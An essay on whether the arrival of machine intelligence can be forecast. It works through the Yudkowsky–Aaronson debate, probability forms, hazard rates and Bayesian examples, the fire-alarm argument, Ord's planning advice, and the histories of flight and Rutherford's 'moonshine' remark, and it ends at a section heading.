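# Can the Arrival of Machine Intelligence Be Forecast When Nobody Can Name a Date?

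## What does it mean to forecast the arrival of machine intelligence?

Machine intelligence, meaning an artificial system that matches people across most intellectual work, has been a goal of computer science since the 1950s. Researchers disagree about when anyone will build it, and some now think someone already has. In a 2009 online video, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expressed very different views on the subject. Volunteers later transcribed the conversation for MIRI's *New Transcript* (2013).

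Yudkowsky and Aaronson were discussing something beyond machine intelligence, an AI able to improve itself until it far exceeds people. Neither saw anything in the laws of physics to prevent it. Yudkowsky expected it within one to ten decades, probably towards the lower end. Aaronson said that a few thousand years seemed more reasonable to him. Yudkowsky replied that this would be four to six times as long as the time since Galileo, and asked where the number came from. Aaronson answered that he had based it on how far AI research had come in 50 years. In the 1960s researchers had treated computer vision as a summer project for a student, and half a century later the task looked more like competing with a billion years of evolution.

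Aaronson explained that by "a few thousand years" he meant that his uncertainty was "in the exponent", so the wait might be hundreds of years or tens of thousands. Yudkowsky replied that someone who really spreads belief evenly over powers of ten should expect the remaining wait to be about as long as the wait so far. He counted from the Dartmouth workshop, which launched AI as a field in the mid-1950s, and got another 50 or 60 years. Aaronson had not meant it so literally, and he noted that belief cannot be spread evenly over all exponents, because equal shares of an endless list cannot add up to 100%.

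Yudkowsky then suggested that Aaronson felt building intelligence was very hard and had picked a number of years that sounded equally impressive, rather than estimating how long it would take. Aaronson called this "basically correct". He was willing to use probabilities where he understood the possible outcomes, but elsewhere he would give a number only as a game. So only Yudkowsky was offering an estimate. Aaronson was saying that the problem is hard and that he did not know how long it would take, and he answered in years because Yudkowsky had asked for years.

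Anyone who accepts both figures will still draw practical conclusions from them. Luke Muehlhauser wrote in MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013) that people should start working now to make AI's effects good if there is a good chance of it arriving within decades, and should attend to other problems if they can be confident that it is thousands of years away.

### Four claims about arrival

Discussions of machine intelligence tend to treat four claims as one: that it is possible, that it will happen, that it will happen by a particular year, and that it will happen in a particular year. Accepting any of these claims commits a person to the earlier ones but not to the later ones.

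Whether machine intelligence is possible depends on physics and computation, and Aaronson freely granted that it is. But in his blog post *The Singularity Is Far*, he said only that superhuman AI might happen if humans survive long enough. The claim that it will happen also assumes that society won't collapse and halt the work, and that people won't decide against it. Muehlhauser counts both a collapse and such a decision among the events that could upset any forecast. Saying that it will happen *by* 2060 adds a claim about speed, and saying *in* 2060 makes that claim so exact that hardly any evidence could support it.

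The probability cannot rise as the claim becomes more specific. Someone might be 99% sure that machine intelligence is possible, 90% sure that it will come and 40% sure that it will come by 2060, but give only a 1% chance to the year 2060 itself. This person favours no particular year but still has a fairly definite opinion about the century. Someone else might decline to give probabilities for any dates because they think nothing justifies them, a state that decision theorists call deep uncertainty.

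### The forms a forecast can take

The table shows four ways of reporting the opinion of one imaginary forecaster. All the numbers are invented.

| Form | Example | What it leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 2045 | How sure she is |
| 80% interval | 2030 to 2120 | Which years inside the span are likeliest |
| Probability by a date | 70% by the end of 2070 | The spread of the chances on either side of 2070 |
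| Distribution over dates | 10% for 2027–2030, 40% for 2031–2045, 20% for 2046–2070, 20% for 2071–2120, 5% for later, 5% for never | Her reasons |

The distribution contains everything in the rows above it. Her 80% interval runs from the year by which she gives arrival a 10% chance to the year by which she gives it a 90% chance. Her point forecast, 2045, is her median date, the year by which she thinks arrival is as likely as not. She is 95% sure that machine intelligence will come, but if she spreads each share of probability evenly over its years, 2045 itself gets less than 3%, and no other year gets more.

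In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord remarks that academics may hope people will read a single forecast year as a median, but most people treat it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened.

A forecast can also be less specific than any in the table and still be informative. In 2013, Muehlhauser named no date, but he thought it unreasonable to be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or to be 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. Anyone who accepts both limits must assign a probability of more than 30% to arrival after 2043 or never, and more than 30% to arrival before 2113.

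The *hazard rate* is the chance that an event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. It differs from the chance that someone assigns today to a distant year. In 2026, the imaginary forecaster gives machine intelligence a 2.7% chance of arriving in 2045. If she reaches the start of 2045 without machine intelligence, and has learned nothing else in the meantime, her hazard rate for that year will be about 5%, because nearly half of her original probability was on earlier years. If the hazard rate is a constant *h*, the chance of arrival within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. A rate of 2% a year gives an 18% chance of arrival within ten years and a 50% chance within about 34.

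A *prior* is the probability someone assigns before considering a given piece of evidence. Yudkowsky called the question of AI's date a battle of the priors, since the event had not happened and each side found most of its information hard to put into words. People often get a prior from a *reference class*, a set of past cases whose frequencies they apply to a new one. The forecast depends heavily on which class they choose. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson compared human-level AI to Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture, problems on which even the best mathematicians of earlier centuries could say little about how far away a solution was. Someone who compares it to large engineering projects instead will get quite different waiting times.

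*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. Machine intelligence can arrive for the first time only once, if at all, so its arrival alone cannot show whether anyone was well calibrated. Judging calibration takes a record of many forecasts. Muehlhauser passes on advice from the forecasting researchers Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock to state explicit probabilities, so that other people can score them and the forecaster can learn from the score.

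To be testable, a forecast needs a probability, a date on which to check it, and an event that people on both sides would recognise when they saw it. The event is the hardest of these to define. Muehlhauser proposed a definition in a 2016 study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. A machine would qualify if it could do 95% of the occupations that the US government lists at least as well as the median-skilled person in each job, with no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times that person's cost. He added that changing any of these thresholds could give a target with different implications. He found that forecasters rarely define their event so closely, so two people who give different dates may be talking about different events.

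### Why the target is vague

Machines do not gain abilities in the order or at the pace that people do. Muehlhauser expected that by the time a system reached human level in the last occupation on his list, it would far surpass people in many of the others. Any definition must therefore specify which abilities count, and the definitions in use differ enough that a system could meet one and fail the others. The most common name for the target is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI's charter, which Information Age quotes, defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The test-maker ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the uses of AI, asks in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026)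 for a system as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer, and judges that the newest model he has tried is "almost" there.

Ord compares the arrival of machine intelligence to hikers climbing a mountain that rises through the clouds. They notice a faint haze and wonder whether they are in the cloud yet. The haze gradually thickens until they can see only eight metres, then thins until they all agree they are above the cloud. They could not have said at any step that the cloud began there. The idea of the cloud was still useful, because it led them to rope themselves together for the poor visibility and bring cameras for the view from the top. It was most useful when they were planning on the ground and least useful in the haze, which Ord thinks AI is now entering.

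In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, already count as generally intelligent. They concede that no "bright line" test exists and that any exact threshold is arbitrary (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, 2026). Their case rests on accumulating evidence in three tiers, which Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego summarises. The first tier is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary discoveries, which few humans ever make. They argue that the models have reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would demand more of machines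 than of people.

Readers of Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, raised two objections to the *Nature* comment. Tim Maudlin argued that good output does not prove intelligence, since a large enough look-up table could produce the same answers with no intelligence at all. A forecaster who cares about what machines can do, and what will follow from it, may leave that question open. Daniel Story's objection is harder to set aside. He noted that the comment starts from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later calls it human-centred bias to demand that such a system handle tasks involving movement and the physical world. The threshold therefore changes during the argument, which also changes the date when a machine would cross it.

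The same dispute arose again in September 2026 over GPT-6 Astra, a new OpenAI model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the "AGI era" had begun, but researchers consulted by Information Age disagreed. ARC Prize declined to call the model AGI, even though it had set records on ARC Prize's own test. AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that Brockman had specified no definition or threshold.

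How much an imprecise threshold matters depends on how the range of dates it allows compares with the gap between forecasts. Suppose reasonable people could place the crossing anywhere within a span of ten years. In 2009, Yudkowsky and Aaronson differed over whether machine intelligence was decades or millennia away, so ten years was trivial and a sharper definition would not have settled their disagreement. But ten years is longer than the entire wait forecast by Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, who gives 2028 or 2029, as Tom's Guide reported in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). A rough threshold is often enough for planning if it tracks the consequences people care about. Ord picks the point at which AI has changed civilisation dramatically, for example by doubling the global rate of technological progress, because many plans need to produce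 results before then.

Vagueness does the most damage when someone scores a forecast. In his 2016 study, Muehlhauser confidently predicted that machine intelligence would not arrive within ten years. Those years have now passed. He was narrowly wrong by the standard of Chen and colleagues but appears to have been right by his own, which covers the work of plumbers and nurses as well as desk work.

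### Three inferences from not knowing the date

Suppose that nobody can name the year. People have drawn three conclusions from this, and the three exclude one another.

In 2009, Aaronson came close to arguing that machine intelligence is far off because nobody can give a date for it. In a comment under *The Singularity Is Far*, Yudkowsky charged him with confusing ignorance of how to build AI with positive knowledge that it was distant. Aaronson largely agreed in *On being wrong about AI* (2023), where he wrote that he had thought he was being radically uncertain, while placing the burden of proof only on those who expected dramatic change.

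Early arrival of machine intelligence would catch the world least prepared, which is a reason to give it extra weight in planning even though nobody can give a date. Ord recommends that governments do this as a hedge, which doesn't require assuming that arrival is near. He also suspects that some people who work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date.

A forecast can be informative without giving a date. Muehlhauser did this in 2013 by setting limits that include no specific year but still rule out many opinions about the date. Refusing to forecast at all can appeal to anyone whose guess has turned out badly, and Aaronson wondered in 2023 whether he should refuse to make predictions from then on.

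## Does "nobody knows when" mean that it is far off?

Many people who work on AI have gone straight from "I do not see how to build machine intelligence" to "machine intelligence is decades away". In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky described the reasons that heads of AI laboratories typically gave in popular articles. They did not know how to build it with present technology, the work they already did was very hard, and the systems they used every day were still stupid in obvious ways. Written out, the core of the inference is short:

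1. I know the field, and I do not see how to build machine intelligence with present methods.
2. Building it will therefore take at least one breakthrough that I don't know of.
3. So machine intelligence is decades away.

Neither of the first two lines is about time. A breakthrough the speaker doesn't know of could come next spring or in 2090, or somebody else could already have made it. The conclusion follows only if the speaker adds a premise: *if the breakthrough were less than decades away, I would already see it coming.* That premise makes the argument valid, but people who argue this way seldom state it, although it is the part most open to doubt.

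### Why two years can look like fifty

Yudkowsky's main objection is that not seeing how to do something feels the same whether the answer is two years away or fifty. Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi both badly misjudged the prospects of their own inventions within three years of completing them. People also said that powered flight was decades away when it really was. Since they would have said this in either case, a listener learns little about the date from hearing it.

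In a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, a MIRI researcher modeled this with a 20-sided die that someone rolls until a 1 comes up. The average wait is 20 rolls, and it stays 20 however many rolls have failed, even just before the roll that succeeds. The player knows in advance that his last estimate will be badly wrong, and he can do nothing to improve it. The hazard rate is a constant 5% per roll, so the chance of a 1 within the next five rolls is 23%. A long expected wait is therefore not enough reason to dismiss the chance of a short one.

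Another reader objected that people can study AI and learn how it is going, which nobody can do with a die. That is true, so the die is an extreme case. A building site is the opposite extreme, because any passer-by can count the floors. Research lies somewhere between the two, and the argument from "I do not see how" works only if progress in research is nearly as easy to see as progress on a building site.

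A breakthrough happens when the best-informed group succeeds, but most people who offer dates have only average knowledge of the field. Yudkowsky thought that few of them corrected for this, and that most judged by how hard the problem seemed to them. He concluded that people can rarely predict timing with confidence more than a year or two ahead, and that even if a few can do better, nobody else knows which people to listen to.

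Researchers also judge difficulty by the tools they have. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how far back one would have to go before a single graduate student today could do, in a week, everything the research community could do with neural networks then. The most common answer was five years. He suspected that researchers who said "decades" were estimating how long the job would take with this year's tools. But the five-year figure only describes how fast things become easy after somebody has first managed to do them, not how soon somebody will manage things that are still impossible. Someone who believes that AI still lacks a crucial idea can therefore accept the figure without changing her forecast.

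### Do the people who say "decades" have a model?

Yudkowsky doubted that most of the dates came from any model of progress. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody would manage in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then getting 50 to 60% right, and a new result of about 70% appeared soon afterwards. Yudkowsky argued that if the panel could say so little about the next two years, it should not be confident about the next ten.

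He also cited a 2017 survey of 352 researchers. One group, asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Another group, asked when machines could fully automate every *occupation*, gave a 50% chance within 121 years. People with a worked-out view would hardly differ by 77 years over such a small change of wording. Readers of the essay suggested that the order of the questions could explain part of the gap. The second group had first answered questions about particular occupations, and may have pushed the last date back to stay consistent with those answers.

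Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and forecasting, defended the panel in *Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models* (2017). To answer Yudkowsky's question, a panellist must decide what "very confident" means, since people use it for anything from 90% to 99%. He must then think of many things that will not happen and pick the least impressive, while an audience waits to laugh if he is wrong. A careful person with a good model would stay silent or answer tentatively.

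Mowshowitz also denied that a long-range forecast has to rest on short-range ones. Someone might think that problems in AI get exponentially harder, that companies chasing profits and test scores will never take the path that leads to machine intelligence, or that machine learning will master many useful tasks but is the wrong approach to machine intelligence. A person with any of these views would expect impressive results every year and still expect machine intelligence to arrive late. These are real arguments for a late date because they supply the missing premise with a claim about AI that other people can examine.

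A reader complained that a view which no impressive result can shift is close to unfalsifiable. The complaint is fair against someone who decides after every success that the task must have been easy, but it has less force against someone who says beforehand which result would change her mind. Mowshowitz doubted that many of the experts had models that would let them do this. He thought most were following their incentives, since a person who wrongly predicts that machine intelligence will arrive soon looks foolish, while nobody will care much about the prediction if it comes true.

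### How much evidence is it?

The best reply to Yudkowsky is a comment under *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* by a reader named Sarah, apparently the writer Sarah Constantin, who was then working on applications of AI. She argued that not seeing how to build machine intelligence is some evidence that it is far off, though not proof. She granted that a secret laboratory might be far ahead of the published research. But she wrote that absence of evidence is weak evidence of absence, and that anyone can use the mere possibility of hidden progress to argue for anything.

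Bayes' rule shows how much this evidence is worth. Suppose that someone starts with a 10% probability that machine intelligence will arrive within five years. She then looks around and finds no visible route to it. Suppose that she would find no route 70% of the time if arrival were that near, and 95% of the time if it were not. Her new probability is the share of all the "no route" cases in which arrival is near:

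(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.070 ÷ 0.925 ≈ 7.6%

The evidence lowers her probability only from 10% to 7.6%. If she thinks instead that a breakthrough less than five years away would almost always be visible, she might replace the 0.70 with 0.10, which would lower her probability to about 1.2%. The table also shows what would happen if she did find a route. It keeps the 95% fixed, and all the numbers are invented for illustration.

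| Chance of finding no route if arrival is within five years | Probability of arrival within five years after finding no route | The same after finding a route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.70 | 7.6% | 40% |
| 0.10 | 1.2% | 67% |

In the top row, breakthroughs give no advance sign, so she learns nothing by looking around. The bottom row is close to the missing premise. Two people who agree that nobody can see a route can therefore give estimates for the next five years that differ by a factor of six, because they disagree about how visible breakthroughs are beforehand.

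To get from 10% down to 1%, she would have to believe that "no visible route" is eleven times as likely when arrival is distant as when it is near. That is a strong claim about the history of technology. Anyone who relies on the bottom row should also raise their estimate to 67% on seeing a credible route. A sceptic who treats the lack of a route as nearly decisive, but dismisses the evidence when one appears, is being inconsistent.

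The right number also depends on the observer's position. Constantin could partly judge hers from new papers at the main conferences, which disappointed her about as often as they impressed her. She would not have expected that pattern if secret research had been far ahead of published research. This is a good reason to doubt that someone had already made the breakthrough in private, but it is much weaker evidence against a breakthrough that was still three years away.

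Her other reasons were about AI itself. Progress on many tests seemed to come mostly from more computing power, systems were very poor at applying what they had learned from one problem to another, and she thought intelligence needed something more like concepts than pattern recognition. She admitted that these intuitions did not come with dates, and that the dates she gave when pressed were inconsistent. She was confident only in rejecting the claim that strong AI would arrive within five to ten years using no ideas beyond those already published in 2017.

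Confidence of that limited kind needs very little evidence. One commenter replied that he had until recently spread 95% of his probability almost evenly over the next hundred years, which gives a little under 1% to each year and a little under 5% to the next five. He could be 95% sure that machine intelligence would not arrive in those five years without having any idea which decade it would arrive in. He would have been just as sure about any other five-year period that century, so his confidence did not come from knowing that its arrival was far off.

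### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Concluding that machine intelligence is far off because nobody knows when it will arrive is similar to concluding that it is safe because nobody knows what will happen. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander gave the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" to the argument that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He wrote that people had reasoned about AI dates in this way for years, and that things sometimes happen soon even when nobody has any idea when they will happen.

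Alexander was answering a post by the economist Tyler Cowen on the blog Marginal Revolution, which The Free Press later republished. Cowen's *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023) is about what AI will do to the world rather than when it will arrive. He wrote that nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels foresaw the changes they would bring, and that nobody can foresee the changes AI will bring. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely", and called existential risk from AI, the danger that it destroys humanity, a distant possibility like every other scenario.

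Alexander looked for a sound argument behind this and tested three candidates on the case of a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. Cowen may have meant that very few things wipe out humanity, so the probability should stay low until someone gives a strong argument for raising it. But there are no past cases of such starships from which to estimate a frequency, and for AI the estimate depends on which past cases are counted. There have been about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, and none has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent species of early human has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%. Readers of the forum LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis".

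Perhaps Cowen meant that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, which would make the risk 1%. But the outcomes are not equally specific or equally likely, so counting them doesn't measure the risk. If it did, anyone could halve the risk by thinking of another hundred harmless things that aliens might want. Or perhaps he meant that a danger without proof counts as zero. Alexander compared this to early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, before anyone had studied whether it did.

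Cowen is more fairly read as arguing about how to decide. He expected enormous upheaval from AI and had funded some work on making it safe. He distrusted long chains of reasoning about unfamiliar futures because destruction is easier to describe than adaptation, so people who keep reasoning grow more pessimistic without learning anything. He also argued that nobody could choose to keep things as they were, because the long period of slow technological change was ending anyway and a society that rejected AI would face a future just as unknown. If we can't foresee the results of any option, including stopping, our ignorance alone can't count against going ahead. That is a reasonable point about decisions, but it doesn't show that the probability of disaster is low, and Alexander was right to ask what probability Cowen meant by "distant".

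Unlikely scenarios, like unlikely single years, can add up to something likely. Cowen treated extinction as one scenario among many, but it may instead be how many different scenarios end. His critics need not accept his view, and the size of the risk depends heavily on who is right.

Alexander ended by proposing that anyone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, and that anyone who prefers another number must make a specific case for it. His example was "are bloxors greeblic?", a question made of meaningless words.

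The rule of giving 50% to any claim we know nothing about fails for dates. Suppose someone claims total uncertainty about machine intelligence, and so gives 50% to its arriving within 10 years and 50% to its arriving within 20. The 20 years include the first 10, so the second decade gets 0%. Despite claiming to know nothing, she is now certain that machine intelligence will not arrive between 2036 and 2046. If she applies the rule directly to that decade, she gets 50% and contradicts herself.

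A rule for one isolated statement can't work for a set of statements that constrain one another. Spreading probability evenly over the dates instead creates its own paradox. Alexander's other demand, that people give a reason for thinking arrival within 20 years either likely or unlikely, still holds.

### The same argument against an early date

Some people conclude the opposite, that machine intelligence will arrive soon, because they see nothing that would stop present methods from reaching it. This assumes that obstacles are visible in advance. Researchers in the 1960s saw no obstacle to computer vision and treated it as a summer project, but it took much longer.

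By Bayes' rule, seeing no obstacle is again modest evidence that arrival is near. If people would see no obstacle 90% of the time when arrival is within five years, and 60% of the time when it is not, then seeing none raises the same 10% starting probability to about 14%. A larger increase requires believing that serious obstacles are usually visible early.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that he was not claiming to know that AGI was imminent. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online material for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, says that not knowing when AI will come is different from knowing that it is a long way off. Many people will claim to know that smarter-than-human AI is imminent or incalculably distant, they write, but nobody knows either. They say it might take another ten years, or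 the breakthrough might come tomorrow.

Yudkowsky and Soares lean towards urgency, and part of their case is a list of forecasts that turned out too slow. Between 2021 and 2023, for example, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their estimate for general AI from 2049 to 2033. Such a record may be a good reason to expect earlier dates, but it is evidence that other people can check and dispute, whereas not knowing the date is no reason to expect an early one.

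In a 2013 post for MIRI, Muehlhauser set a limit of 70% on confidence that AI would arrive within 30 years, and the same limit on confidence that it would take more than 100. He cited research suggesting that experts judge badly where they get no feedback, and nobody gets feedback on the first creation of AI. Computer hardware had improved steadily for decades, but better hardware does not by itself produce the software, and he knew of no comparably steady trend in software except possibly in chess. He also listed events that could change the date. AI could come sooner if neuroscientists worked out the brain's methods, or if a success as public as Sputnik started a race between governments. It could be delayed if progress in chips stalled or each new discovery took more effort than the last.

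Muehlhauser admitted that he had not explained how these considerations led to his limits. The considerations support wide uncertainty much better than they support the specific figures of 30 years, 100 years or 70%. The limits also depend on what people knew in 2013. Someone who is now 90% sure that machine intelligence will arrive by 2035, or that it will not arrive before 2150, exceeds these limits. That confidence could be justified, but only by something people have learned since 2013.

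### Planning without a date

Even a reliable forecast of a late arrival would not show that preparation can wait. Yudkowsky, borrowing an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argued that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. He added that anyone who recommends waiting should have a schedule for what to do and how long before the landing to start. Without one, he thought, they were just putting it off. Mowshowitz agreed, and wrote that reliably knowing AGI was forty years away would itself be quite an alarm.

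Yudkowsky's essay offers a test for people who feel too uncertain to act. They can imagine that everyone on Earth gave machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years and agreed on the right response. If acting would then feel easy, they were hesitating because they feared looking foolish, not because they were unsure of the date. Grace (2021), an AI forecasting researcher, understands the "fire alarm" in Yudkowsky's title as an event that would let everybody know that concern had become socially acceptable. Whether such an event will come is a different question from whether anyone can forecast the date, because people might agree to act without a good forecast, or have one and be too embarrassed to act on it.

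In the Forethought essay, Ord warns policymakers against two mistakes. One is to choose whichever credible date is most convenient. A minister who hears that machine intelligence might take three years or thirty may plan for thirty, since nobody can prove him wrong. Ord compares him to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to his town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't because the experts also consider that outcome credible. The other mistake is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which Ord expects to happen only when the events are already under way and only the bluntest responses are left.

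The volcano example makes Ord's case look easier than it is. Volcanologists can draw on instruments and records of past eruptions, while estimates for machine intelligence rest much more on judgement. Someone who thinks that nothing justifies a probability will deny that she is in the mayor's position. The mayor also knows what an eruption would do and that he can protect people by moving them. And his danger is more urgent than the one Ord expects. Ord gives transformative AI, meaning AI that has changed civilisation dramatically, about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. At a constant hazard rate, that is about 4.4% a year, less than a quarter of the risk from the volcano.

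Part of the comparison still holds despite these objections. If the volcanologists gave figures ranging from 2% to 40%, the mayor would still be wrong to plan as if the chance were zero. But he would need to know more before deciding how much to do, since he might draw up an evacuation plan at 2% and move the hospital at 40%. Ord's example is a good reason to prepare for an early date, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on preparing.

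Ord applies the same reasoning to late dates. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect, and he once thought there was no time left to write another. But he estimates only a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive first, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results would still find it their best option about half the time after allowing for this risk. He also advises anyone working towards a late date not to tie their plans too closely to the present, because the leading companies, the main techniques and the people in government may all be different by 2035.

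## What do the histories of flight and nuclear energy show?

Not seeing how to build machine intelligence is good evidence that it is far off only if people can usually see breakthroughs coming. Writers who think people usually can't tend to cite two cases, the aeroplane and the nuclear chain reaction. In both, one of the foremost experts on the subject was pessimistic shortly before the breakthrough. The stories are broadly true, but people have embellished them and left out details that affect what we can conclude from them.

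### Fifty years or a thousand?

In the summer of 1901, Wilbur and Orville Wright went home after a disappointing season of glider trials. In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that Wilbur then predicted powered flight would take a thousand years. In other retellings, he predicted fifty.

In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, Wilbur Wright said he had told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, and that he had distrusted himself and avoided predictions ever since. The figure of a thousand years seems to come from Orville's later memory of a remark on the journey home. Neither figure comes from a document of 1901, and both men were looking back after they had flown. Wilbur may also have exaggerated his error out of modesty, since he was speaking at a celebration. Still, it seems safe to say that in 1901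 one of the two people who would solve the problem of flight thought it was decades away.

The Wright brothers flew on 17 December 1903, and the longest of their four flights that day lasted 59 seconds, according to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly*. By October 1905 their third machine could bank, turn, circle and stay up for half an hour, and the magazine counts it as the first practical powered aeroplane. Wilbur had predicted that flight would take fifty years, but it took two or four, depending on whether you count the 1903 flights or the 1905 machine.

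The other famous forecast appeared in the New York Times 69 days before the Wright brothers flew. After a machine built by Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution failed, the paper's editorial of 9 October 1903 called the attempt a "ridiculous fiasco", as IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years* recounts. The writer reasoned from evolution that if nature needed a thousand years to make a bird with rudimentary wings fly well, and ten thousand for a bird with no wings, then mathematicians and mechanics might manage a flying machine in "from one million to ten million years".

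This story is funnier than Wilbur's but much weaker evidence. The writer was mocking Langley, had no expertise in flight, and got the number from an analogy with evolution, which can't plan or copy. The editorial's criticism of Langley's machine was also fair. Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong* concedes that the machine wasn't going to fly until another designer rebuilt it years later, and that it barely flew even then.

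The astronomer Simon Newcomb is a better example of an expert who got it wrong. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quotes against him a passage in which he considered it proven that no combination of known substances, forms of machine and forms of force could make a practicable machine for flying long distances. He published an article against flight on 22 October 1903, less than two months before the Wrights succeeded. His authority lasted even after they flew. According to *They Wouldn't Believe*, many of the brothers' acquaintances avoided mentioning the reported flight to them because it was embarrassing to discuss anything so preposterous. The brothers did not fly in public until 1908, so a careful newspaper reader in 1906 could still have believed that flight was far off, more than two years after it had happened.

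### What Rutherford called moonshine

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus and ran the Cavendish Laboratory at Cambridge, opened a discussion on changing one element into another at the British Association's meeting in Leicester (A. F., *Atomic Transmutation*, *Nature*, 1933). A post on the physics blog Backreaction, *Advent calendar #23* (2011), reproduces two accounts of what he said. According to The Times of London, he explained that a single reaction could release much more energy than the proton that caused it had supplied, but that this would not happen on average. He called this "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was talking moonshine. *Nature*'s report condensed this to a sentence warning that such hopes were "the merest moonshine".

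Rutherford was discussing one method. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had built a machine in his laboratory that fired protons, the nuclei of hydrogen atoms, at a lithium target. Each lithium nucleus hit by a proton split into two helium nuclei and released a great deal of energy. But *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) explains that only a tiny fraction of the protons hit a nucleus, and accelerating all of them took far more energy than the few hits released. To use invented numbers, if each hit returned 50 times the energy of one proton but only one proton in a million hit, the experimenters would get back 0.005% of the energy they had put into the beam. Backreaction calls Rutherford's remark perfectly reasonable in this context.

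Reports differ on how much more Rutherford meant to rule out. In the version that Badash and colleagues quote, he limited the remark to what people could do "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The Calgary Daily Herald of 7 October, in an extract on the quotations page *Ernest Rutherford*, had him add that the knowledge might be of practical value some day, though he saw no indication of it yet. The wording that people credit to The Times also varies. In Today in Science History's *Moonshine Quotes*, he doubts that power will come from "these atoms", which might mean only the ones he had been discussing. *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a two-line cable in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, included no qualifications.

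The editors of Leo Szilard's memoirs quote a harsher version from a 1939 biography, in which Rutherford says that we cannot control atomic energy to any commercially valuable extent and are "not likely ever to be able to do so". If he said that, he did make a forecast about every method, and it was badly wrong.

The historian of science John Jenkin suggested in a 2011 paper that Rutherford did not believe his own denials. According to the blog Backreaction, Jenkin thought Rutherford was well aware that neutrons might unlock nuclear energy. In the passage the blog quotes, Jenkin argues that Rutherford was deliberately trying in his later statements to disguise and postpone a new weapon and a dreadful war.

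Rutherford had thought about the danger. In 1903 he joked to a colleague that the right detonator might turn the whole Earth into helium, and in 1916 he told a public meeting that he hoped nobody would release the energy until people had learned to live in peace. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also says he feared its release. But he wrote to an old friend, apparently around 1920, that he slept soundly because, on a planet this old, such a thing would have happened long ago if it were feasible. Badash and colleagues, who quote the letter, suggest a simpler motive for the moonshine remark: wild newspaper stories irritated him. The letter is too old to show what he thought in 1933, so Jenkin could still be right, but irritation is enough to explain the remark.

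On the more generous reports, Rutherford said that one method would not produce power, and nobody has ever got useful power from it. If those reports are right, the mistake was made by anyone who concluded that no other method would work soon either. That conclusion assumes that a better method would already have been in sight. Part of one was, because James Chadwick had identified the neutron in Rutherford's own laboratory in 1932, and a nucleus does not repel a neutron, which has no electric charge. And if Jenkin is right, we can't learn from the speech what Rutherford expected, so we can't count it as a failed forecast.

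### From the idea to the reactor

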